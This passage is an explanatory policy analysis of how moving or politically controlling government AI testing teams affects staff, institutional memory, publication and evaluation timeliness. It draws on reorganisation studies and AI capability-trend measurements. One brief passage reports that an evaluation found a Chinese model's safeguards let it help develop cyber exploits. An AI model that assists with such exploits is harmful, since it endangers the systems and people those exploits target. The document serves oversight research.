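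The centre has also published assessments of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's report. The centre had finished it nine days earlier, 22 days after the model's release. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and similar overall in ability to an American model released six months earlier. It also reported that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, the kind of finding one might have expected the June order to suppress.

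The centre published at least two assessments of Chinese models in the year before June 2026, both from the company DeepSeek, and at least three in the following six months. These counts do not show that the halt increased its output, because companies were also releasing strong models more often and the counts leave out the models that matter most to the dispute. The centre's public evaluations do include a joint British and American test of a model before its release, but that test predates the first renaming. American models had therefore largely disappeared from the public evaluations well before the order. The centre had carried out about 40 evaluations by May, so most of its testing was already confidential.

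So the order probably changed the public record less than the reaction to it implied. It mattered more for the future, because it made reports on American models even less likely just as those models were becoming more dangerous. The administration may have exempted Chinese models because anyone could already download them or because reports on their weaknesses supported its policy, and the releases fit both explanations.

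Citing press reports, Khanna also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's plan had asked for them. The key findings on GLM-5.2 support him, since they cover capability, hacking and safeguards but not censorship. Concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons can't explain the omission. It could reflect a political decision, a shortage of staff or a judgement that other tests were more urgent.

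### Control without a transfer

On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

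According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier. Their involvement therefore began in about April, two months before Cairncross helped to order the publication halt. The October plan came too late to have caused the halt, but the informal arrangement may have made it easier to impose. That arrangement may not have been necessary, though, because the White House could have asked Lutnick to give the same instruction.

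In November ABC News cited two former officials as saying that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC did not say whether the three officials had physically moved. The centre remained a Commerce Department unit.

An informal arrangement avoids much of the disruption of a formal transfer like the British institute's, because staff keep the same employer. It is also easier to reverse, which helps if it fails but gives staff little assurance about who will set their priorities next year.

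Without a formal transfer, it is hard to tell who is responsible for the centre. Two members of Congress wrote letters about it within seven weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. Budd addressed his to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy. Khanna wrote to Lutnick and asked him to justify actions that the White House had reportedly taken. A formal transfer would at least give Congress one official to hold responsible for both the centre's budget and its instructions.

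Outsiders cannot easily check the centre's role either. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing new models, and Reuters reported that the centre was involved. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published it. Cairncross's office later declined to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a campaign group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

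Responsibility for coordinating AI policy changed hands in 2026. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had coordinated it for eight months before leaving that post, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October the president made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating the government's work on AI. The centre's informal reporting line to the White House depended on the people at each end, and both ends were changing.

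### Independence or influence

Critics of the White House link fear that political staff will alter or soften findings to please AI companies, which the administration has largely trusted to police themselves. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but the publication halt shows that White House officials can withhold results. Withholding results also makes it much harder for outsiders to discover whether anyone has changed them.

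The Commerce Department was not especially neutral either. Its main purpose is to promote economic growth, and some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the energy, defence or state departments because that purpose can conflict with testing for safety. Being part of NIST gave the centre some distance from politics but did not protect Burns's job or the centre's freedom to publish.

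Supporters of the link expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models shows why a testing team might want that. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department formally decided to impose export controls on both, but the real decision came from a struggle among people close to the president. The centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on its technical abilities, but the centre's findings apparently had little effect on the decision.

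The dispute is also evidence against the supporters' view, because it took place while Fall was director and after Cairncross and Kratsios had begun to co-manage the centre. If the link was working as intended by then, it did not give the testers much influence. The October plan might do better, because officials who work in the White House every day are more likely to be present when decisions are made. But three officials advising the president have less time to supervise tests, and a small centre has few senior people to spare.

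The conflict between influence and independence is sharpest when the centre tests American models, because a bad result could embarrass a company the president supports. The centre had stopped describing those tests in public.

### Money and proposed laws

The centre's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects. The British institute had almost six times that much money and more than three times as many staff.

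OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none from the American centre. The centre might have found some and shared them only in confidence. But with a third of the British institute's staff, it would probably have found fewer even if it had kept the same name, director and freedom to publish throughout.

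Congress has considered giving the centre more money and a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June 2026, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but House rules barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A separate draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. It would also have the centre license the private organisations that audit AI models. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July, and it had lost most Democratic support because of a provision overriding state AI laws.

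The smaller bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do roughly what it already does, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Writing the centre's role into law might reassure recruits, but it would not stop another order like the one in June unless Congress also required the centre to publish its results or limited who could tell it not to publish them.

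In November, four months after the committee considered the bill, the Associated Press still reported the centre's annual allocation as $10 million. Supporters of the White House link had hoped it would lead to a larger budget, but it had not yet done so.

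## Studies that measure many reorganisations at once

The seven cases are not a random sample of reorganisations. A reorganisation usually leaves a detailed public record only if auditors or legislators investigate it, and they have little reason to investigate a small transfer that went smoothly. Hardly anyone would have written about the radiation laboratory in New York if it had carried on much as before after joining the Department of Homeland Security. The cases can therefore show how a reorganisation damages a specialist team, but not how often this happens.

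Studies of many reorganisations are a better guide to how common and how large the effects are. Their main weakness is that they measure money, morale or staff turnover across whole organisations, not whether a small technical team can still do its work.

### What 51 British reorganisations cost

The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) counted more than 90 reorganisations of British departments and their arm's-length bodies, such as executive agencies, between May 2005 and June 2009. The auditors surveyed the 51 most significant. Choosing them by importance rather than by how badly they had gone avoids much of the selection problem. But the survey leaves out 42 mostly smaller changes, which would probably have included any transfer of a single team.

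Three-fifths of respondents reported a short-term fall in morale, and a third reported a short-term fall in productivity. The productivity result is milder than the case studies' findings. However, the respondents were the reorganised bodies themselves, and some may have played down their difficulties.

The auditors put the total cost at £780 million, or about £15 million per reorganisation. The bodies had reported £550 million of this, including £140 million they still expected to spend. The auditors estimated the other £230 million, for activities the bodies had mentioned but not costed. Staff costs made up 41 per cent of the total, mainly from redundancy payments and raising some salaries to match others.

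Costs varied widely around the average. Complex mergers typically cost more than £25 million. The simplest changes only moved responsibility from one department to another, such as when the transport department took over supervision of the government car service from the Cabinet Office. The auditors did not give a separate average for these transfers, which are the closest match to moving a testing team.

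Information about benefits was worse. None of the six departments that answered had set measures of the benefits it expected, yet two said the benefits already exceeded the costs. One finance director told the auditors that "it was never made clear what the intended benefits were". About three-quarters of the arm's-length bodies had set measures of benefits.

Figures support some of the reported benefits. The health department spent £61 million rationalising its arm's-length bodies and was on course to save £255 million by 2008-09. FCO Services, which provides support services to the Foreign Office, changed its legal status in 2008 and reported that customer satisfaction had risen from 74 to 80 per cent over two years.

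The Office of the Third Sector, which dealt with charities and voluntary groups, is a closer parallel to the AI Security Institute because the government put it in the Cabinet Office. More than three-quarters of the partners and officials the auditors asked thought it had succeeded in giving these groups more influence across government, which supports the argument that a unit gains influence by being at the centre. But the office also had its own minister, and its job was to win influence, whereas a testing team also has to produce sound technical results.

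The National Audit Office's *Reorganising government*, a later summary of its work, accepts that reorganisations can bring benefits if ministers know what they want and officials plan realistically. But it says there is often no direct relationship between changing a structure and delivering services better.

### The £15 million estimate

The Institute for Government reached a similar figure in its 2010 study. Departments had not tracked their costs, so the Institute reconstructed them for four new departments from interviews, annual reports, staffing statistics and committee evidence.

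| New department | Year created | Estimated cost (£ million) | Share of administrative budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation, Universities and Skills | 2007 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Energy and Climate Change | 2008 | 15.7 | 20 |
| Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | 2001 | 31.0 | 18 |
| Work and Pensions | 2001 | 173.4 | 3 |

The familiar figure of £15 million comes from the two cheapest departments in the table. The Institute noted that the figure matched the auditors' average, but this may be partly a coincidence. The auditors' average mixes expensive mergers with cheap transfers, and about 85 per cent of the spending was on arm's-length bodies. The Institute was costing new departments, which need offices and staff for a new team of ministers. A testing team that moves to an existing department needs neither, so its move could cost less than £15 million.

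Cost is also a poor guide to success. The Department for Work and Pensions was by far the most expensive of the four, yet it was one of the three changes that senior officials praised most often in interviews with the Institute. Its preparation was unusually thorough. The officials had worked on these reorganisations themselves, so their praise is not independent evidence, but they were willing to criticise other reorganisations.

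### The 20 per cent rule

The Institute for Government also estimated the value of the work lost in a reorganisation. It assumed that a fifth of staff would lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months. That is a 4 per cent loss over ten months, or about 3.3 per cent of a year's staff costs. A department that spends £100 million a year on staff would therefore lose work worth about £3.3 million.

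An endnote to the Institute for Government's 2010 study shows that these percentages are assumptions. The share of staff comes from two publications on managing change, one in a Canadian management magazine and one by the consultancy Mercer. According to both, about 20 per cent of employees stay disengaged and resistant however well managers handle a change. The Institute assumed that each of these people would lose 20 per cent of their working time, or about 1.6 hours a day. It had no measurements of output from any of the departments, and most of the private-sector experts it consulted did not feel able to suggest even a range. It gave no source for the ten months.

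The Institute considered the estimate conservative, and it may be, but it is very sensitive to its assumptions. The estimated loss would be a quarter as large if both percentages were 10 instead of 20, and five times as large if all staff lost 20% of their productivity.

One published result doesn't seem to follow from the rule. The Institute put the lost productivity at the environment department at £10 million or more, which under the rule would require annual staff costs of about £300 million. But it also said that £10 million was 6 per cent of the department's administrative budget, which makes that budget about £170 million. Even if the whole budget had gone on salaries, the rule would give a loss of less than £6 million. The Institute may have included staff paid from other budgets, but it does not say so.

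In 2019 the Institute for Government published a new estimate of up to £34 million for lost productivity, on top of direct costs starting at £15 million. *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) instead treated £34 million as the total, with £19 million of it for lost productivity. The Institute's own summary calls the £34 million a further cost, so it should be added to the direct costs. Under the rule, a loss of £34 million implies staff costs of about £1 billion a year, so the figure is for a very large organisation.

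Later writers have given the rule more weight than its origins justify. Dunton presents it as an observed pattern, writing that reorganisations "tended to come with" this loss of productivity, though he adds that they can take much longer than ten months. In 2026 Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach* listed the rule alongside the auditors' figures for the aid merger, which come from departmental records.

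The rule also assumes that reluctant staff stay and work more slowly, so it leaves out departures, which caused most of the damage in the move to Kansas City. In a team of a hundred specialists, a few resignations could matter more than all the effects the rule includes.

### Repeated reorganisation in Flanders and elsewhere

In *More reforms, less innovation?* (2017), Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen of the University of Antwerp studied the effects of repeated reorganisation on 45 public bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They scored each past reorganisation 1, 2 or 3 for its expected impact, divided the score by the number of years since the reorganisation, and squared the result, so that recent changes counted most. They then compared each body's total with the average. In a survey, the head of each body rated how well innovation, risk taking, willingness to experiment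 and creativity described it. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for innovative culture between 0 and 1.

Bodies with a heavier history of reorganisation had less innovative cultures. Each additional unit of history, which is roughly the average body's total, was associated with a culture score 0.014 lower, a tiny difference against an average score of 0.67. But the most heavily reorganised body had about 16 units, which implies a score around 0.22 lower than if it had never been reorganised. The study suggests that an ordinary amount of reorganisation does little harm to innovation, but an extreme amount may do a lot.

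Even this result is uncertain. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.029 per unit to a rise of 0.001. A few bodies had far heavier histories of reorganisation than the rest and could account for much of the result. The survey also measured culture only once, so it can't rule out that governments reorganise less innovative bodies more often. Wynen and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to explain the result, because many of the reforms had political or ideological causes unrelated to performance.

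The researchers scored a move to another ministry as a minor change, the same as a change of name, and the absorption or loss of a unit as a major one. Because of the squaring, a major change counts nine times as much as a move to another ministry in the same year. The researchers chose these scores by judgement rather than measurement, so the study can't confirm that transfers do little harm.

The researchers explain their results with threat rigidity, a theory from organisational psychology. When people feel threatened, leaders tend to keep decisions to themselves and staff fall back on familiar routines. A single reorganisation might cause this temporarily, but if another follows quickly, people don't have time to recover. The Flemish study did not measure whether decisions became more centralised, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

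*Repetitive reform*, later work by the same group (Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues), summarises a study that followed 34 Flemish bodies from 2012 to 2016 and found that absence from work rose significantly after a series of major reforms. This is better evidence than the culture survey because it follows the same bodies over several years and uses attendance records instead of managers' opinions. The summary does not give the size of the increase.

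Wynen, Boon and colleagues used the Australian public service's staff survey and found that employees who perceived more organisational changes also reported less support from their managers for innovative work. Because both measures come from employees' impressions, stress could explain part of the link. A stressed employee may notice more changes and also rate their manager more harshly.

Repeated reorganisation may make a testing team less independent. Verlinden, Van Doninck and colleagues (2021) report in *De impact van veelvuldige structurele hervormingen op publieke organisaties* that it made staff in Norwegian government bodies more likely to keep quiet about controversial problems to protect themselves. Kleizen (2020), in *Legacies of the past*, found that senior managers of frequently reorganised bodies felt they had less autonomy, and that such bodies paid more attention to political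 signals. He warned that this could affect supervisory agencies that are supposed to be independent. AI testers who behaved in the same way might soften an awkward finding without any minister asking them to.

These studies support one another less than the same number of independent studies would, because they share several authors and the same theory, and some use the same Flemish records. Verlinden and colleagues want governments to consider what an organisation has already been through before changing it again, but they say their work is not an argument against reorganising.

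That advice matters because the same bodies tend to be reorganised repeatedly. Hamblin and Plimmer (2023), in *Instability in New Zealand's Public Sector*, adapted the Flemish method to 16 ministries and departments and 20 health boards between 2007 and 2016. About half of the ministries and departments had no restructuring, while one had 11. They measured how often these changes happened, not their effects, so the study shows which bodies are most exposed to repeated reorganisation but adds no evidence of harm.

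### Hospital mergers in England

In *Can governments do it better?* (2012), the economists Martin Gaynor, Mauro Laudicella and Carol Propper compared the same hospitals before and after a merger, which the Flemish study of culture could not do for the bodies it covered. Between 1997 and 2006, 112 of England's 223 short-term general hospitals took part in a merger, and the economists compared them with hospitals that had not merged. They argued that politics had largely decided which hospitals merged, so the merging hospitals were not simply the ones already heading for trouble. If they are right, the comparison is close to an experiment.

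They found little sign that the mergers had achieved anything except reducing activity. Merged hospitals had fewer staff but also treated fewer patients, so productivity did not improve. Their deficits grew, patients waited longer and there was little evidence that clinical care improved.

This is the strongest evidence here that a public-sector merger can fail to deliver its promised gains, but hospitals are a poor model for a government laboratory. Hospitals employ thousands of people, most of whom would find it hard to leave the health service without changing career or moving house, while AI researchers can resign and find a better-paid job in the same city. The hospital mergers also combined two organisations that did the same work, often so that managers could cut capacity, whereas a testing team that moves to a new department has no equivalent team there to merge with. The hospital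 results are more relevant to a government that wants to combine two technical units to save money.

### Staff who did not choose their employer

In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), the management scholar J. Daniel Kim studied workers whose situation was much closer to that of a transferred team. They were employees of start-ups that large companies had bought. Kim used US census records to compare them with people the buyers had hired in the ordinary way. Both groups were new to the company, but only the ordinary recruits had chosen to join it.

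In the first year, 33 per cent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 per cent of the ordinary recruits. Kim attributed the gap to a mismatch between what the acquired staff wanted from a job and what the buyer offered. In support, he found that the employees who seemed to prefer start-ups most strongly were the most likely to leave.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choice perfectly. Some acquired employees receive money from the sale and can afford to leave, and a buyer may dismiss people whose jobs duplicate existing ones. People who join start-ups may also change jobs more readily than others.

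AI testers resemble Kim's acquired employees in one way, since many would not have applied to an ordinary government department. But a team that changes department usually keeps its colleagues, work and place in the civil service, while a start-up that joins a large company may lose its whole way of working. Civil servants also join knowing that a prime minister can move them. The British aid merger changed people's jobs more than a simple transfer would, yet attrition rose by only about two percentage points. Kim's gap of 21 points is therefore more useful as a warning of how much attrition could rise than as a forecast.

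### How governments forget

None of these studies measures institutional memory. The National Audit Office recognised its loss as a cost of reorganisation but left it out of its £780 million estimate because it was too hard to quantify. Most of what researchers know about institutional memory comes from interviews and case histories.

In a 2009 article, *Bureaucracies remember, post-bureaucratic organizations forget?*, Christopher Pollitt argued that old-fashioned bureaucracies remembered well because they had long-serving staff, orderly files and settled routines. Modern governments restructure often, rely more on temporary staff and keep their records in computer systems that they soon replace. Pollitt offered this as a hypothesis for others to test. It is plausible, but an old bureaucracy could also remember the wrong things, and a stable department may ignore a good archive.

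Alastair Stark came closer to testing it in *Explaining institutional amnesia in government* (2019). He drew on interviews with officials in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and found that staff turnover and reorganisation were among the reasons governments forgot what they had learned. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out how forgetting happens, but they can't show how much a particular reorganisation contributed, partly because officials can't report knowledge they never knew their department had.

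*Institutional Memory as Storytelling*, a short 2020 book by Jack Corbett, Dennis Grube, Heather Lovell and Rodney Scott, examines four policies on housing, energy, family violence and justice in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It questions the idea that an institution has a single memory to lose, and concludes that memory consists largely of stories that people tell and revise, and that many of those people work outside the department responsible for the policy.

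On this view, people who stay in place during a reorganisation remember some of what a testing team learned. They include engineers at AI companies who have worked through the team's findings and scientists at partner agencies. A reorganised team could recover part of what it had lost by asking them, if its new staff knew whom to ask.

This also helps to explain why governments seldom measure institutional memory. A department would have to find out what its staff knew before the reorganisation, including their contacts in other organisations, and test the same knowledge afterwards. The British departments in the 2010 audit generally did not even set a budget for reorganising. A loss of memory can also go unnoticed for years, until someone needs to know why an earlier team made a decision and nobody can explain it.

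## What the cases predict for an AI testing team that is moved

In the larger studies, an ordinary reorganisation does modest harm. Some of the seven cases went far worse, so a forecast for an AI testing team depends largely on which case its move most resembles. In the table, the aid column combines Britain and Australia, and the homeland security column combines the FBI's cyber centre with the New York radiation laboratory.

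| | US farm research | Aid ministries | US homeland security | UK vaccines | UK nuclear | UK AI testing | US AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved whole or split | Whole | Split | Cyber centre split, laboratory whole | Split | Whole | Whole | Did not move |
| Forced change of place | Yes | Mostly no | Laboratory no, cyber centre unclear | None reported | No | None reported | None reported |
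| Pay terms | Lower local rates | Unequal for years in Britain | Not known | Not known | Raised, later set by the regulator | Special allowance apparently kept | No change reported |
| Leaders kept | Top managers only | Senior aid posts cut | Not known | Mostly gone beforehand | Not known | Partly | No |
| Mission kept | Yes | Tied to foreign policy | No | In part | Yes | Yes, with extra tasks | Mostly |
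| Main confounder | Earlier decline in staff | Aid cuts | FBI expansion, laboratory's earlier decline | End of the emergency | Pay rises before the move | Testing accident, lost access, new money | New administration |
| Staff | About half left in a year | British adviser roles fell 14% | 18 people for 307 cyber posts, laboratory down from 54 to 35 | Not counted | Recruitment rose | Not known | Some left, number unknown |
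| Memory | Three-quarters of 2018 staff gone by 2021 | Methods survived better than expertise | Not measured | Written advice did not reach the successor | No reported loss at the move | Not known | Some experienced staff remain |
| Output | Fell, then largely recovered in two years | Continued, with weaker project designs in Australia | Cyber work delayed, two laboratory programmes closed | Supply continued | Inspections continued | Continued | Tests continued, public reports restricted |

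### What went with loss, and what with recovery

Losses were heaviest where staff could stay in the same place or with the same employer only by leaving their team. The agricultural researchers had to relocate to keep their posts, and the FBI's cyber staff could stay at the FBI instead of moving with their team. Most British aid staff faced no such choice, and attrition in their merged department rose only slightly. A testing team that changes department but keeps its office is more like the aid staff in this respect. Its members can find work at AI companies, but they could do that before the move too. The AI Security Institute's researchers could not stay in their old department, DSIT, because the British government abolished it.

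Breaking up a team did damage more slowly. Aid specialists mostly kept their jobs, but the foreign ministries removed senior posts in their field and rewarded people who left it. When the Vaccine Taskforce split, no one took responsibility for its work as a whole.

Staff numbers recovered where managers could hire. The nuclear inspectorate raised pay and the agricultural agencies offered remote posts, while the radiation laboratory could not replace anyone and kept shrinking. Output recovered sooner than experience, particularly in work with written procedures or a legal deadline. Output may recover more slowly in AI testing, where procedures change every few months and the law sets few deadlines.

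### Where the cases disagree

The nuclear inspectors and the radiation laboratory both moved whole and had opposite experiences, so keeping a team together is not enough to protect it. The inspectors' work was always in demand because nuclear operators needed their permission. The radiation laboratory's work was easier to replace because the Department of Homeland Security could buy research from larger laboratories. An AI testing team is somewhere in between. Ministers want its advice, but no company needs its approval, and a minister who lost interest in it could pay private evaluators instead.

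The agricultural researchers left even though their mission stayed the same. The American AI centre stayed in the same department but still lost three directors and much of its freedom to publish, while the British institute changed departments and went on publishing. On those two cases alone, moving looks safer than staying, which probably shows how much depends on the government of the day.

It can also be hard to tell when a mission changed. When the British institute took its present name, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told MPs that the new name better reflected the focus on security risks. That was 17 months before the institute changed departments, so the Cabinet Office would not necessarily have caused a further shift towards security research in 2027.

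Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. For example, pay fell only where staff also had to relocate, so the table cannot show how many people would have left because of lower pay alone.

### The cost to a team of 100

A simple calculation can estimate how much work a team might lose in a move. It assumes a team of 100 people with normal attrition of 10 per cent a year. It also assumes that each departure above that rate loses the team nine staff-months of work, because the post is vacant for six months and the replacement then works at half speed for another six.

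| Scenario | Excess leavers | Staff-months lost | Staff-months available | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity rule, ten months | 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Attrition doubles for a year | 10 | 90 | 1,200 | 7.5 |
| Half the team leaves in 18 months | 35 | 315 | 1,800 | 17.5 |

The top row applies the Institute for Government's 20 per cent rule. In the middle row, 20 people leave instead of the usual 10. In the bottom row, 50 people leave when the team would normally have lost 15.

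If attrition rose by two percentage points, as it did in the aid merger, the team would lose only two more people than usual and 1.5 per cent of a year's work. If it rose by 21 points, the gap Kim found among employees of acquired start-ups, the team would lose nearly 16 per cent of a year's work. The scenario in which attrition doubles falls about halfway between these. The scenario in which half the team leaves is closer to the move to Kansas City, so it applies more to a forced relocation or a large pay cut than to an ordinary transfer.

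Slower work and extra departures can happen together. Adding the top two rows gives a combined loss of 130 staff-months, or about 11 per cent of a year's work. This is slightly too high, because someone who has left cannot also be working slowly.

If people leave at an even rate through the first year, about 53 of the 90 lost staff-months fall within that year and the rest fall in the second. A review at the first anniversary would therefore miss about two-fifths of the loss.

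The results are sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Assumptions | Attrition doubles for a year | Half the team leaves in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 staff-months (7.5%) | 315 staff-months (17.5%) |
| Three months vacant, three at half speed | 45 (3.8%) | 158 (8.8%) |
| Twelve months vacant, twelve at half speed | 180 (15%) | 630 (35%) |
| Normal attrition of 20% | 180 (15%) | 180 (10%) |

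The time needed to replace people matters as much as the number who leave. A new nuclear inspector took four years to train, and new clearance rules could easily keep a researcher out of sensitive work for months, so the slow case is plausible. A higher normal attrition rate means more excess leavers in the column where attrition doubles, but fewer in the column where half the team leaves, because more of those people would have gone anyway.

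During a hiring freeze, ordinary departures also reduce a team's capacity. If 20 people left a team of 100 evenly over a year and the team could not replace any of them, it would lose 120 staff-months that year and finish with 80 people.

For a small team, resignations are a bigger danger than low morale. Five excess leavers cost 45 staff-months, more than the whole productivity rule.

### Losing everyone who knows one test suite

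That figure of 45 staff-months is an average, and it could badly understate the harm if the five people were the only ones who understood a test suite. If they had built the team's tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the team would lose under 4 per cent of its annual working time but all of its ability to adapt those tests. Their replacements might not even reach half speed after six months, because nobody would be left to teach them. The US agricultural grants agency had this problem when it lost nearly all of its small budget team.

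If people left at random, a suite would seldom lose all its builders in an ordinary year. In a hypothetical team of 100 people with ten suites, each built by a separate group of five, the chance that at least one suite loses all five builders is only about 0.2 per cent if 20 people leave at random. If 50 leave, it is about one in four. The real risk is higher in both cases because colleagues who work closely together often leave together, sometimes for the same company.

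A lost suite is expensive to replace. AISI spent "thousands of hours" building its evaluation suites in a year when it tested 16 models, according to its report *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Harder tests cost more. Testers usually have skilled people attempt each task to measure how long it takes a human. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that doing this twice for each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Those hours amount to about 21 staff-months, not including the time to design the tasks.

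AI models cannot yet replace the staff who leave. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models could still help new staff write code and run existing tests, so replacements may become productive faster than they once did.

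### Why a delay costs more in AI

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. Task length is how long a human expert would take. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 2.8 times in ten months, the period in the productivity rule, which is a roughly sevenfold increase. If the best model could complete eight-hour tasks when a government announced a move, its successors ten months later could complete tasks of about 55 hours.

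This result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would mean growth of only 2.7 times in ten months. The recent trend seems fairly robust to errors in measuring how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 per cent either way, growth over ten months would be between about 5.8 and 8.5 times. The reanalysis could not rule out a bias that would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

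A task's difficulty does not necessarily rise in proportion to its length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The relationship between length and difficulty was steadier for longer tasks, which are the ones that matter for current models.

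Other critics doubt that the trend describes real work. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time are 33 times what OpenAI's internal data imply, and 41 times what Google's imply. Naam also found slower growth inside OpenAI than the forecasts predicted. These findings are a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of danger. They are less reassuring for a testing team, because its own tests are also benchmarks, and models will outgrow them at the pace seen on benchmarks.

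AI capabilities probably improve at different rates in different subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Tests of hacking ability may therefore go out of date sooner than tests of laboratory advice.

This can happen quickly even without a reorganisation. METR is a specialist organisation with a stable team, but it struggled to make long tasks fast enough. It introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and on 8 May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

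Suppose a government team's hardest tasks are four times as long as the best model can manage. At METR's rate, the team has about seven months before models catch up. If a move delays the next version of the suite by ten months, then for about three months the team can report only that a model has passed every task.

The team cannot make up those months later. A farm grant that arrives two months late still pays for research, but a test that finishes two months after a model's release cannot warn ministers before criminals have access to the model. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, even without disruption to METR's IT or management. Developers may give a government team little more time than that before a release, so a fairly small slowdown could make the results too late to serve as a warning.

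### Predictions that could fail

The British institute's move on 21 July 2026 offers a chance to test these arguments. The predictions in the table assume that the institute keeps its pay allowance and stays together.

| Outcome | Prediction | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Attrition among technical staff in the year to 20 July 2027 is 2 to 15 percentage points higher than in the year before | The change is outside that range |
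| Memory | On 21 January 2028 staff can rerun at least eight in ten of the suites used in July 2026, but at least one suite has lost most of its builders | Staff can rerun fewer, or every suite has kept at least half its builders |
| Output | The institute publishes at least 80% as many research reports in the first half of 2027 as in the first half of 2026, but releases fewer new test suites in April–December 2027 than in April–December 2025 | Reports fall further, or new suites do not fall |
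| Company access | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let the institute test at least one model before release in the first half of 2027 | Any of them releases a major new model in those months without doing so |

Attrition seems most likely to rise by about five percentage points. That is far below Kim's gap. It is more than in the aid merger because competition for AI researchers is much fiercer than it was for aid officials. An MP could obtain the figures with a written question. Even if attrition rises as predicted, higher salaries at AI companies could be the cause, so it would be useful to compare attrition over the same months at an AI testing body abroad that had not moved.

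The prediction about memory follows from the imagined team with ten suites. If 20 people left in the first year and five in the next six months, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one suite lost three or more of its five builders. To check the other half of the prediction, someone who did not build a suite should rerun it on an open-weight model and compare the result with the original. An open-weight model suits this check because an old copy stays the same, whereas companies alter and withdraw closed models.

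Publications should hold up for a while because many of them will report work that began before the move. New suites are a better indicator of the team's capacity because the people who build them are the hardest to replace. This prediction could prove wrong if the extra Budget money pays for more people to build suites, though probably not before the autumn of 2027, because hiring and training them takes time.

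The prediction about access is the most confident one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked with the institute in its first year, and it has since signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Access was never complete, however. In 2024, two years before the institute changed departments, *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reported that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a government answer to the House of Lords about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, described its role as scientific research. If companies do withhold models in 2027, an instruction from Washington or another testing accident is a more likely reason than the institute's new parent department.

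The prediction for the American centre is different because its main problem has been control over its results. If White House officials continue to manage it, it will not have published a single full assessment of an unreleased American model by 31 December 2027.

### Terms that would change the forecast

Written terms, agreed before the move or soon after it, could improve most of these outcomes.

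Protecting pay would do the most to retain staff. The new parent should guarantee the team's allowances by name for at least two years, for replacements as well as existing staff. Attrition might then rise by only two or three percentage points. If the allowances lapsed, losing half the team would become a realistic scenario. Good pay won't help if the team cannot hire, so the parent must also let it fill vacancies.

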